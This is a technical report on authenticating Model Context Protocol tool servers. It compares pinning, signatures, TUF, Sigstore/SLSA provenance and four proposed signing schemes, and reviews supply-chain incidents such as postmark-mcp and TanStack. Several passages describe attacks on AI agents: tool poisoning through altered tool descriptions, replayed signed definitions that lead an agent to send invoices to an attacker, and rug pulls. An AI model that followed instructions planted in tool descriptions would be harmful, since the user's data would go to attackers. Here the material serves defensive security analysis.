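Under trust on first use, the host accepts the first key it sees and refuses any other key later. This takes no preparation and protects existing users if someone takes over the server afterwards. It fails if the attacker was there from the start. The developer of the fake `postmark-mcp` package published every release of it, so a host would have recorded the impostor's key as the right one. When a publisher changes keys for a legitimate reason, users see the same warning as in an attack, so it is hard to tell the two apart.

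To avoid relying on the server for the publisher's key, the host's developer can build the key into the application, or the user can copy it from the publisher's documentation. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes hosts that pin a publisher's key in this way and check every later release with it. This keeps out an attacker who controls only the server. But the key and the releases are often published through the same account. For example, a key on a project's GitHub page doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the developer's GitHub account.

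A host can trust a name, meaning whoever controls a certain domain or account, and rely on a third party to confirm who that is. Assay's design note uses Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived signing certificates to people who log in with an existing account. Names are easier to manage than keys, but they can change hands, as the expired domains and abandoned GitHub accounts in MCP catalogues show. The rules for which names to trust can also be too broad. One sample policy in the note accepts any signer with an email address at the company's domain, so a single stolen mailbox would be enough to sign a tool.

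Metere's hosts keep an organisation's own list of trusted keys, which nobody can change while the program is running. Each entry also sets the levels of sensitive data for which the key's owner may clear a server, and can have an expiry date. In the development version, a key for community projects can clear servers only up to the level "internal", so a thief couldn't use it to get a server approved for anything more sensitive. The weak point is the administrator who maintains the list, who can add an impostor's key by mistake or forget to remove a former supplier's.

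An organisation with its own list can also vouch for a server whose publisher signs nothing. Metere wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail server, for which Google provides no such signature, and solved this with a signed extension that names the server and the Gmail tools the agent may use. The host refuses any other tool before it contacts Google. A list of names alone does not show whether an approved tool's description has changed, so the host would still have to compare definitions.

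### Genuine signatures in the wrong place or at the wrong time

A signature remains valid after use, and anyone can copy it. An attacker can therefore replay a genuine signature, that is, reuse it in circumstances the publisher never intended.

Assay's signature covers the tool definition but not the address of the server that offers it. An attacker could copy the `read_invoice` definition, signature included, and offer it from another server. Every check would succeed, and the agent might send its invoices to the attacker. This is provider misbinding with a valid signature. Metere's format can prevent it with a signed list of the hosts for which a document is valid, but the list is optional. Metere's sample document doesn't have one, so it would pass the checks from any address.

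An attacker can also reuse an old signature. Suppose release 1.2 of the invoice reader had a flaw that release 1.3 fixed. Both releases have valid signatures, so someone who controls the download site can offer 1.2 as the latest release, which is a rollback attack. They can also hide 1.3 from hosts that already have 1.2, which TUF's *Security* calls an indefinite freeze attack.

The simpler schemes do little about this. Assay's draft states that it has no protection against replay. It records a signing date that the signature doesn't cover, so anyone can alter the date. Bernstein's signature covers the version number, but the listed checks don't compare it with the number seen before. Metere's keys can expire, but expiry and revocation for individual documents are future work.

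The most complete method is The Update Framework (TUF), a general specification for software updates begun in 2009. It divides signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The current keys of all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Files that nobody approved |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all target lists | Mixtures of old and new lists |
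| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | Old information presented as current |

Each signed document has a version number and an expiry date. A host accepts a new one only if

version ≥ last version seen, and current time < expiry date.

Suppose a registry distributed manifests this way and let each timestamp last one day. A host with a record of release 1.3 would reject the old list because its version number is lower. A host without that record has no higher number to compare with, but it would reject the old timestamp once it expired, so the attacker could deceive it for a day at most. TUF can't force an update through if the attacker blocks the connection, but the host can detect that something is wrong.

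An automated system has to keep signing new timestamps, so the timestamp key must be on a machine connected to the internet. Someone who stole it could make old information look current but couldn't approve a new file, because that requires the targets key, which TUF recommends keeping offline.

To replace or revoke a key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root document. It must meet the signature requirements of both the old document and the new one. If the old document requires two signatures and the new one three, the new document needs two from the old set of keys and three from the new set. Because each root document is signed with keys from the one before, a host that has been switched off for a year can catch up by checking them in order. Someone who controls the download site can hide a revocation, but only until the host's current root document expires. If attackers steal enough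 root keys to sign on their own, the specification's advice to users is to assume that the attackers already control the affected machines.

Without TUF, an organisation can change keys by hand by adding the new key to its list, waiting for the publisher to re-sign everything and removing the old key. This revokes the old key only where somebody edits the list, and it also rejects harmless older releases that the publisher hasn't re-signed.

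TUF doesn't establish trust on first contact, because the host must already have the first root document. Someone also has to run the service and guard the offline keys, which is reasonable for a registry but a lot to ask of a volunteer who maintains one server. TUF deals with files, so a host that uses a remote server would still have to compare the live definitions with the signed ones.

### Signing or pinning?

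Pinning a hash is much simpler. The host records the hash of each approved definition and blocks anything that differs. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that does nearly this. It sits between the host and the server and withholds all tools and descriptions until the user has reviewed them. If a tool changes later, the program blocks it until the user approves it again. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server. Trail of Bits also calls this trust on first use, although here the user reads the text before trusting it. This approach works with every existing server because the publisher doesn't have to do anything.

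A pin stops every change to the fields it covers, while a signature lets the authorised publisher make changes, so which is better depends on who makes the change.

| Event | Pinned definition | Signed definition |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher corrects a mistake | Blocked until approved | Accepted |
| The publisher adds harmful instructions | Blocked until approved | Accepted |
| A thief uses the publisher's signing key | Blocked until approved | Accepted until someone revokes the key |
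| An intruder without the key edits the definition | Blocked until approved | Refused |
| An attacker offers an older definition | Blocked until approved | Accepted unless the host checks freshness |
| The code changes behind the same definition | Accepted | Accepted |

On security alone, the pin does better in most of these cases, and it is the only one of the two that reliably catches a rug pull by the publisher. But how well it protects users depends on how carefully they review changes before approving them. At the rate of change that Ameur and colleagues measured, someone with ten servers would get about 25 approval requests a month. Trail of Bits expects people to stop reading them, and recommends that organisations with fast-changing servers have security engineers review the changes centrally.

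Assay's design note lists other drawbacks of pins. They don't show who published a tool, people have to distribute the hashes by hand, and there is no way to revoke a pin. Pins can also have the same gaps as signatures. Assay's existing pins contain hashes of only the input schema and description, so a destructive tool could lose its warning mark without changing the hashes.

A host can pin the approved definition and use signatures to sort later changes. It automatically rejects a new definition that lacks a valid signature from the known publisher. Otherwise, it shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side. This won't reduce the number of review requests much, since publishers make most changes themselves, but the reviewer no longer has to guess whether a plausible new sentence came from the publisher or from an intruder without the key.

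## Can a server be traced to its source code and build?

A signature on the invoice reader's manifest shows only that someone with the publisher's key approved the tool definitions, not what code the package contains or where that code came from. Build provenance is a signed claim that a particular workflow built a package with a particular hash from a particular repository and commit. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the steps for the build system. Without build provenance, a reviewer who has read the source code can't tell whether users will install the same code.

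Most package pages on npm link to a source repository, but GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) points out that npm doesn't verify this link and that the link doesn't point to a specific commit. The developer of a malicious package can link to any respectable project.

### How Sigstore signs a build

npm and PyPI both rely on Sigstore for provenance signatures. People can sign through Sigstore by logging in, but a build job has to prove its identity without a person present. Suppose the invoice reader's developer publishes release 1.3 through GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service.

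1. GitHub issues the running job an identity token, which names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. This is the job's workload identity.
2. The job creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public key, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks that the token comes from GitHub and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
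4. The job signs the provenance record with the private key, then discards the key.
5. The job submits the signature to a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone installs the package, but the log entry shows that the job signed while the certificate was still valid. A project can also search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

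Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI can't share the token itself because it is a credential. The certificate makes the same identity public. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of undici, a JavaScript library whose certificate names the repository `nodejs/undici`, the workflow file `release.yml` and the branch `main`.

The developer no longer has a long-lived signing key that someone could steal. But anyone who obtains a job's token before it expires can sign as the project.

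### What the signed record contains

The record follows in-toto, an open format for attestations about software. A simplified one for the invoice reader, with invented values, might be:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "invoice-reader-1.3.0.tgz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9c1e..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "repository": "example/invoice-reader",
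    "commit": "4b7d...",
    "workflow": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
    "builder": "GitHub-hosted runner"
  }
}
```

The subject identifies the package by its hash, and the predicate contains the claim about it. Other predicates can hold the results of a scan or a code review.

npm adds a second attestation, which the registry generates when an authorised user publishes the package, according to npm's *Generating provenance statements*. A package's page then links to the build file and the log entry. It also displays a warning if the source commit or repository has disappeared, as npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes. This may happen fairly often with MCP servers, given how many dead repository links Kraishan found. The old signature still verifies in such a case, but nobody can read the code behind it.

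### How far can the build itself be trusted?

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that defines the usual layout of provenance records and grades the builds that produce them. The current version, 1.2, was released in November 2025. SLSA's Build track has four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
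| Build L1 | A provenance record, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | A record that a hosted build platform generates and signs | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The same, from a platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

A record of the source used in a build can expose some attacks but not others. According to SLSA, attackers made Webmin's build system use source files that didn't match the repository, and a provenance record would have exposed this by identifying the real source. At SolarWinds, attackers planted a program in the build platform that added malicious code during each build. A record of the source would not have shown this, and only a better-protected platform makes such an attack harder.

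In May 2026, attackers published malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance. TanStack makes open-source libraries for web applications. According to SLSA (2026), an attacker proposed a change to its repository, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the repository's own privileges. The code left poisoned files in a cache that the release workflow later reused. When that workflow ran, the planted code read the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages. The attackers compromised 84 package files across 42 packages, with attestations that named the right repository, workflow and branch.

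Several reports said these packages met Build L3, but npm's provenance reaches only L2. The SLSA project argues that a platform that met L3 would have kept one build from poisoning another's cache. The project has an obvious interest in blaming the platform rather than the specification, but its argument is sound, because L3's requirements for separate caches and protected signing secrets cover almost exactly what failed. The project also admits that no rule applied to the attestations could have protected the build. To reach L3 on GitHub, developers currently call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users have to trust whoever controls it.

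The attack left one clue outside the attestations. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, but standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. TanStack wasn't monitoring for failed runs that published packages either, and learned of the compromise from outside researchers (InfoQ, 2026).

An independent organisation can also rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines, where a poisoned cache at the original builder wouldn't affect the copy. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same bytes, a difference between the two packages would expose the tampering. But the rebuilder first has to find the source. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026), a study of four package registries, found no valid repository address for 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

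### Checking GitHub's MCP server with ToolHive

ToolHive, a program from the company Stacklok, runs MCP servers in containers. A container image bundles a program with nearly everything it needs to run, including its libraries. When a user starts a server from ToolHive's built-in registry, ToolHive computes the image's hash, finds the attestations for that hash, verifies their signatures and compares the provenance with values in the registry entry. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* lists those values for GitHub's MCP server.

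| What ToolHive checks | Required value | Substitution it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Image hash | The hash in the attestation | An image that someone altered or replaced after the build |
| Source of trusted keys | Sigstore's public service | A certificate from an authority that the attacker set up |
| Repository | `github/github-mcp-server` | An image from a copy of the repository or one with a similar name |
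| Workflow | `docker-publish.yml` | An image from another workflow in the same repository |
| Runner | GitHub-hosted | A build on a machine that the attacker supplied |
| Certificate issuer | GitHub Actions' token service | A certificate that someone obtained through another login service |

If an attacker steals a password for the container registry and uploads a malicious image under the genuine name, the new image will have a different hash, so the old attestation won't match it. If the attacker copies the repository and runs an identical workflow, Sigstore will issue a valid certificate, but the certificate will name the copied repository. However, an attack like the one on TanStack would pass every check in the table.

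For the last check, the address in the entry belongs to the service that issues GitHub's identity tokens, while Sigstore issues the certificate. Stacklok is therefore slightly wrong to describe the check as requiring a signature from GitHub's certificate authority.

By default, ToolHive only warns when verification fails and starts the server anyway. Users have to select the strict mode to block it.

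The example names a specific repository, which is much better than requiring only that a release have some valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro tested the weaker approach with a rule in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. The test used 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks in which someone had stolen a maintainer's credentials. The rule flagged 17 releases and missed the other 24 because their packages had no earlier evidence to compare with. The attackers could have got 13 of the 17 past the rule by adding provenance from their own repository, which a check on the repository's name would have caught.

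But the entry doesn't specify a branch, tag or commit. A check against these values alone would therefore accept an older, vulnerable image from the same workflow. Requiring the certificate's full identity to match would cause frequent alarms, because many projects sign each release from a new tag. Santos-Grueiro found that this stricter check would have raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed this way. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced that to 13.9%. The paper's compromise is to require the same repository and workflow, accept any tag, and check branches only for projects that sign from maintenance branches.

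### How many MCP servers have provenance?

Nobody appears to have published a count of MCP packages with provenance on npm, PyPI or the container registries. MCP Market's *Provenance Monitor* lists a small dashboard that tracks provenance for servers on npm and PyPI, but gives no totals.

Across npm, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Both samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. Many MCP servers are small projects that release less regularly, so a smaller share of them may have provenance. However, new projects may be more likely to start with a workflow that adds it.

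In a scan of 33,563 server builds, the software company Island found that 92% of packages with an identifiable owner didn't match an organisation verified by GitHub. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports this figure under the heading of trust and provenance, but it doesn't measure how many servers lack provenance. Island explains that a match confirms control of a domain, not where a package came from.

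Users can check a package's provenance on its PyPI page. The page for *mcp-verify* (2026) shows full provenance for release 0.0.2, while the page for *lastseen-mcp* shows none for release 0.1.2. Both pages include a reminder that PyPI distributes packages but doesn't audit them.

### Pinned servers with new dependencies

Provenance for the invoice reader's package covers the code in that package, but the server also uses libraries that the user's machine downloads separately. The package normally lists a range of acceptable versions for each library. For example, it might accept any release of a PDF library from 4.0 up to 5.0, and that library has dependencies of its own. Pinning the server to release 1.3 keeps these ranges the same, but the versions installed can still vary within them.

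A narrow version range gives little protection. The range `~1.2.3` accepts 1.2.4 but not 1.3.0. It would still have matched malicious releases in the npm attacks that Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* discusses, because the attackers published them as small patches.

Corelight measured the effect on one of its own workstations. Zorz reports that one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, even though its configuration was unchanged and its release was fixed. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP development kit. The coding assistants on the workstation started their servers with `uvx`, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. One project had a lock file with the hash of every dependency, but `uvx` ignored it and used the version ranges instead.

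Most launches reused files already on the machine. One server started 162 times in a week, but the cache held only 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days. Each rebuild could have fetched a malicious release if one was online at that moment. Zorz reports no malicious code among the new versions in the test, but a self-spreading program had infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI in June.

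Corelight also reviewed a non-random sample of 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies afresh at some point. Some of these servers do so at every launch, but others do so only when someone installs them or builds an image, so the total overstates how many can change from one launch to the next.

The company then froze five servers by pinning the source commit, installing each server once from a lock file with hashes, starting the installed copy directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times and their packages never changed.

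| How the host starts the server | What stays fixed | What can change while the configuration stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Package runner without a version | The package's name | The server and all its dependencies |
| Package runner with an exact version | The server's own package | Its dependencies |
| Copy installed from a lock file with hashes | The server and every package in the file | The language runtime and system libraries |
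| Container image by tag, such as `latest` | The image's name and tag | Everything in the image, if the publisher moves the tag |
| Container image by digest | Every file in the image | Nothing in the image |

A digest is the image's hash, so it fixes the whole dependency tree. How the publisher built the image still matters. Docker (2025) introduced commit pinning for its MCP catalogue, but a fixed commit doesn't determine the dependencies unless the build also uses a lock file.

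No method in the table covers code that a server downloads after it starts. Mitchell reports that Island found 32 servers with code that appeared to fetch remote content and run it.

Frozen servers also miss security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day. Updating every package as soon as a new release appears brings back the original risk, but a short delay reduces it. The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's study stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and refusing releases less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41. An urgent security fix may justify skipping the delay.

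An organisation can check whether it uses a flawed library by consulting a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. ZAP, an open-source security scanner, publishes one for its MCP Integration add-on, with the name, version and any recorded licence of each library. In SLSA's analogy, an SBOM is the ingredient label on food, and provenance is a seal that protects the label. An SBOM doesn't show that the components are safe. It also describes only one build, so for a server like Corelight's, a list from release day would soon have been wrong.

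Each library also needs its own provenance. In the event-stream attack, someone added a harmless dependency to the popular npm package event-stream and later published a malicious update to that dependency. The update didn't match the code on GitHub, but provenance for event-stream alone would not have revealed this. SLSA is still developing a separate track for dependencies.

### Honest builds of harmful code

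Provenance works best against someone who can upload a package but can't run the project's build. Santos-Grueiro notes that in the attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition library on PyPI, two malicious releases in December 2024 came through the project's own workflow, while two later ones came from an attacker with an access token that the project hadn't revoked. A check for missing attestations flags only the later two. Provenance records can still help after an attack, and Steindler, in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems*, cites their use in the response to this one.

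Even a perfect build platform will package harmful code if it is in the repository. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have committed the line that copied emails, built the package at L3 and published it with valid provenance. The provenance would have named the developer's repository rather than Postmark's, but only users who knew which repository to expect could have noticed the difference. If a rogue maintainer of the genuine project had added the line, the provenance would have named the expected repository.

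Version 1.2 of SLSA addresses part of this with a Source Track, which covers evidence of how a commit entered the repository. For instance, a company could require proof that the project enforces code review, so that a thief with one maintainer's password couldn't add code alone. A reviewer can still approve a harmful change by mistake, and many MCP servers have only one maintainer, so nobody else can review changes.

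A remote server raises a different problem, because the user never receives the program. The operator of a remote invoice reader could publish its source code, its provenance and the digest of its container image. A user could verify all of these and still not know whether the machine that receives the invoices runs that image. To confirm this, the user would need an attestation from that machine.

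## Which signing schemes have been proposed for MCP, and are any in use?

The Model Context Protocol doesn't require signed tool definitions, and the definitions have no signature field. Outside developers and researchers have proposed at least four signing schemes. Only Metere's scheme appears to run in a product, which Metere's company makes.

### What the protocol requires

The specification marks binding rules with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD. Model Context Protocol sets these rules for tools:

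| Subject | Binding | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Hosts treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Servers announce changes to their tool list |
| Server identity | Nothing | Hosts don't rely on a server's own name to tell servers apart |
| User consent | Nothing | A person can refuse any call and sees the arguments before the host sends them |
| Server behaviour | Servers validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | |

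A server can ask the host to copy a tool's argument into the header of a web request. If the tool's header setting breaks the format rules, the host must drop that tool but keep the server's others. A signature check could work the same way, but the existing rule covers only formatting.

A June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is not binding, because it is in lower case and the page makes such words binding only in capitals. The page also says that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles".

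Syed (2026) goes further in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, stating that the specification defines no normative security requirements. The binding rules above contradict that claim, but it would be correct if limited to the authenticity of tool definitions.

Metere separates three questions about server identity. The certificate behind an encrypted connection shows that the host reached the address it asked for, and OAuth determines whether the user may use the server. Neither shows whether the user's organisation has approved that server as a source of tools. The July 2026 release tightened the login process. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, login services should now include a value that names the issuer, and hosts must check it when it is present. This value identifies the login service, not the tool's publisher.

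### Four schemes that sign different things

There are two other proposals besides Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission and gkanellopoulos's Canonical Tool Manifest Specification. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Secure Tool Manifest framework. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a security layer called MCP Secure.

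| Scheme | What the signature covers | Who signs | Where the signature is | Unsigned servers | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested Tool-Server Admission | A document that clears a server for sensitive data | A signer on the host's own list | At a fixed address on the server | Refused or allowed with a warning, depending on the version | 48 tests and about 41,000 machine-generated inputs |
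| Secure Tool Manifest | Each request for a tool | The agent's operator | With the request and in the operator's log | Unaffected, but unsigned requests fail | Simulated workloads of up to 50,000 requests |
| MCPS | Each message and, optionally, each tool definition | The sender or the tool's author | In the message or tool list | Allowed without checks unless the host sets a minimum | None |
| Canonical Tool Manifest | Seven fields of a tool definition | The publisher, through Sigstore | In a separate file, with a record in a public log | No rule in the announcement | One unchanged tool and four altered ones |

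Metere's document contains the server's identity, publisher and version, and the level of sensitive data it may handle. After verifying the document, the host checks its own list of permitted tools for that server. The list contains only tool names, so Metere leaves detecting changed tool definitions to separate monitoring software.

Jamshidi and colleagues use "manifest" for something else, a record of one request that the model makes:

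*M* = (*M*ᵤ, *M*ₘ, *τ*).

Here *M*ᵤ holds what the user can see, such as the task. *M*ₘ holds the tool, its inputs and the permitted access, and *τ* is the time. The operator's system checks the record against its policy and signs it. Before the tool runs, the system verifies the signature and adds the record to a log. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single value, so a later change to any entry can be detected.

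This protects a request from tampering between approval and execution, but does much less against tool poisoning. If a poisoned tool description leads the model to request the wrong invoice, and the policy lets the agent read invoices, the system will still sign the request.

In MCPS, each agent and server has a passport, a signed credential that ties its public key to a web address. A Trust Authority, which any organisation can run, issues the passports. Sharif defines five levels of checking.

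| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| L0 | None |
| L1 | Signed messages and a passport from any Trust Authority |
| L2 | The same, with a Trust Authority that the verifier already trusts |
| L3 | L2, plus valid signatures on tool definitions and proof that the passport's holder controls its web address |
| L4 | L3, plus passports on both sides, a security audit and live checks for revoked passports |

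The draft's definition of L1 makes little sense as written. An attacker could set up a Trust Authority and issue a passport to a malicious server, which would seem to satisfy L1. But elsewhere the draft counts a passport that doesn't lead back to a trusted authority as L0, so no cases are left for L1.

According to Sharif's summary, signatures cover the "full tool object", but the signing procedure includes only the name, description, input schema and author's web address. This procedure and Assay's planned extension both leave out the annotations, while the Canonical Tool Manifest Specification includes them.

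These differences matter if an intruder breaks into the accounts department's invoice server but doesn't get any signing keys. In the table, MCPS runs at L3.

| What the intruder does | Attested Tool-Server Admission | Secure Tool Manifest | MCPS | Canonical Tool Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the description of `read_invoice` | Missed | Missed unless the resulting call breaks the policy | Caught | Caught |
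| Marks `delete_invoice` as read-only | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Adds a tool called `delete_everything` | Caught | Caught if the policy doesn't allow the tool | Caught | Caught if the host refuses unsigned tools |

An organisation could use Metere's scheme to decide which servers and tools its agents may use, and the Canonical Tool Manifest Specification to detect changes in their definitions.

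### Two schemes built around a removed handshake

The second version of MCPS, which Sharif published on 21 August, still has hosts and servers exchange passports and minimum levels through the opening handshake, `initialize`. MCP's July 2026 release had removed that handshake more than three weeks earlier.

The design also relies on that exchange to stop a downgrade attack, in which someone between the two sides deletes all mention of MCPS so that they continue without it. Both sides compute

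*h* = SHA-256(JCS(host's parameters) ‖ JCS(server's result)),

where JCS is the canonical form described earlier and ‖ joins the two strings. Each side signs *h* and checks the other's signature. If an attacker has changed either message, the two values differ. Under the new protocol there are no such messages to hash.

Replay protection also makes MCPS harder to run across several copies of a server. Each message contains a random number, and the recipient rejects any number it has seen before. With the default settings, it has to store each number for six minutes, which covers the five-minute limit on a message's age plus one minute for inaccurate clocks. All copies of the server would need to share one record of these numbers. This would reintroduce a shared store similar to the session store that Model Context Protocol (2026) had just made unnecessary.

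MCPS could still work between hosts and servers that support an older version of the protocol. Companies have twelve months to prepare for the new version, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. After that, Sharif's design will need another way to deliver passports.

Metere's scheme has a smaller version of this problem. A remote server can still publish its document at a web address. A local server has no web address, so Metere's scheme included the document in the server's reply to `initialize`. The reply to `server/discover` could carry the document instead, but hosts don't have to send that request.

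### What the tests measured

All 48 of Metere's automated tests passed. In the adversarial tests, the software rejected 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid documents, and accepted two valid names and two valid documents. It then rejected all 27,025 different tool names and all 14,378 forged documents that a language model, Llama 3.2, generated. The generated names used tricks such as lookalike letters and extra commands.

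These large numbers add little, because the software accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches one on the list, so a disguised name fails for the same reason as a random word. The model also had no private key, so it couldn't produce a valid signature. The small set of tests was more useful, because it showed that an earlier version didn't properly tie a document to the server presenting it.

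Metere also tried the software with Google's live Gmail server. The software let the model call a permitted tool and blocked another before contacting Google. This shows that the list of permitted tools works with a real service. The trial couldn't show the same for a server's signed document, because Google doesn't publish one.

Jamshidi and colleagues used GPT 5.3, LLaMA-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 to simulate between 100 and 50,000 requests. In four scenarios, including health records and financial analysis, the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of invalid requests, and verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average. The researchers also tested the system with one part switched off at a time.

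| Configuration | Invalid requests accepted | Replays detected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| No signatures | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| No check of the time | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| No log | 1.9% | 98.5% |
| No canonical form | 6.7% | 95.2% |

The results support using signatures and time checks together, but some are hard to explain. A correct program rejects every expired request and practically every forged signature, so the complete system should have accepted almost no invalid requests. Removing the log also more than doubled the share of invalid requests accepted, even though the log records a request only after the system has accepted it.

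Verification also succeeded only about 80% of the time, whatever the workload. Jamshidi and colleagues largely blame delays in sending key revocations to the verifier. In the largest run, one key had more than 7,400 such failures. If many of the rejected requests were valid, the system would be very frustrating to use. The paper defines a rate at which valid requests are rejected but doesn't report it.

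The paper's mathematical treatment of replay has a gap as well. It bounds the chance of a successful replay by

*P* ≤ *ε*/*T*,

where *T* is how long a request stays valid and *ε* is the uncertainty in timing. In the paper's example, *T* is 300 seconds. If *ε* were one second, the bound would be 0.33%. Doubling *T* would halve the bound, even though an attacker would have twice as long to reuse a copied request. The formula therefore describes errors near the expiry time, not a replay within the valid period. Other researchers would struggle to repeat the experiment, because the list of settings still contains placeholders such as "specify actual scheme".

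The only evidence that the Canonical Tool Manifest Specification works is gkanellopoulos's demonstration, in which the software blocked all four altered tools. Any correct hash comparison would have blocked them. It is harder to tell how often the software would block a tool after a legitimate update because the publisher forgot to sign it. Ameur and colleagues found that tool definitions change often. A publisher would have to sign a new manifest for nearly every change.

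MCPS has no reported evaluation. None of the other schemes' evaluations involved independent publishers signing their own servers, so there is no evidence yet of how many would sign or how well they would look after their keys.

### Where the proposals stand

Metere's scheme ships with both editions of Enclawed, a program for running agents. One edition is open, and the other is stricter and meant for regulated organisations. Metere reports that both editions run in production, but that public MCP servers don't publish the signed document.

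The paper is inconsistent about whether Metere has submitted the scheme to the MCP project. It lists submission as future work, but its acknowledgements refer to a companion proposal numbered 2809. The MCP project's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, in a version from 16 May 2026, lists 32 final and four accepted proposals. Number 2809 isn't among them, and none of them concerns signing tools. The closest is SEP-1024, on security requirements for installing local servers.

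There is no sign that the maintainers have accepted 2809 since then. The project closes proposals that go six months without a sponsor. Judging by its number, 2809 dates from between late April and early June, so without a sponsor it would have been due for closure by early December.

MCPS is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit one. The IETF listed the March version of Sharif's draft as an individual submission, with no working group or other body behind it. The words "Standards Track" at the top show that Sharif intends the draft to become a standard, but do not mean the IETF has approved it. The August version expires on 22 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

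gkanellopoulos has published version 1.0 of the Canonical Tool Manifest Specification with working software. The announcement names no adopters and invites host developers and server publishers to try it.

The MCP project's Server Card group is developing a standard way for a server to publish information about itself at a fixed web address, so that others can examine it without connecting to the server. The project described this work as continuing in August 2026. A card would be a convenient place for a signature, but an unsigned card would be no more reliable than the server's other statements, since an intruder on the server could probably edit both. Neither the August roadmap nor the May list of proposals includes a standard for signing bundles, the archives that package a local server for easy installation.

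The August roadmap has five priorities:

- messages for long-running agents;
- a common way to connect to local and remote servers;
- agent identity and security for companies;
- better handling of tool results and large tool lists;
- better development kits.

None of these involves signing tool definitions. Work on agent identity is meant to let a server recognise the agent that calls it, not to tell a host who published a tool.

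Proposals within these areas get faster review. The maintainers don't automatically reject others, but warn that time to review them is scarce.

Proposals have little time to make the next release of the Model Context Protocol, planned for 30 March 2027. To be included, a proposal must be final by mid-January, when the release closes to new features. A final proposal needs working software as well as approval. Anything later has to wait for the following release, due on 28 September 2027.

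An optional extension could be ready sooner. The project's working group on file transfers produced a rough design in about a month and expected to finish it before the end of 2026. But only the project's working groups and interest groups can start an official experimental extension, so anyone proposing a signing scheme would first have to persuade one of them.

### Should the protocol require signatures?

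None of the four proposals would require every MCP server to sign its tools. Jamshidi and colleagues' system comes closest because it refuses every unsigned request, but the operator signs those requests without involving the server's publisher. Sharif's proposal requires signed tool definitions only at its two highest levels. Metere wants the protocol to standardise the signed document but keep it optional, although the strictest hosts would refuse servers without one.

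Metere argues for a standard format because a signed document is currently useful only to hosts whose developers have agreed on its format with the publisher. With one official format, a publisher could sign once for every host, and the official development kits could check signatures by default. Only the protocol's maintainers can set that format for everyone. Metere adds that standardizing will get harder as more software depends on connecting without a signature check.

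The best argument for making signatures compulsory is that an attacker can delete optional ones, a weakness of Assay's scheme.

The MCP project's experience with tool annotations suggests that voluntary signing would spread unevenly. According to the project, making annotations optional kept the work easy for server authors, but many servers have none. Hosts are supposed to assume the worst about a tool without annotations, including that it may be destructive, but they vary in how strictly they do so.

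The Agentic AI Foundation favours a small core protocol, with advanced features in optional extensions, so that simple servers can stay simple. This is a reason not to make signatures compulsory, but it isn't a reason to reject Metere's proposal, which would be optional. The main obstacle is that the maintainers have put their limited time into other work.

The maintainers of the development kit also told Shaikh and Montaruli that protection should come from the host's review of tool calls. As an example of controls outside the server, the Agentic AI Foundation describes GitHub's system for automated workflows, which runs its MCP server in read-only mode and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions. A gateway between the agent and its tools determines which tools the agent can see. An organisation can set this up without waiting for a publisher to sign anything, though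 it wouldn't catch a changed description.

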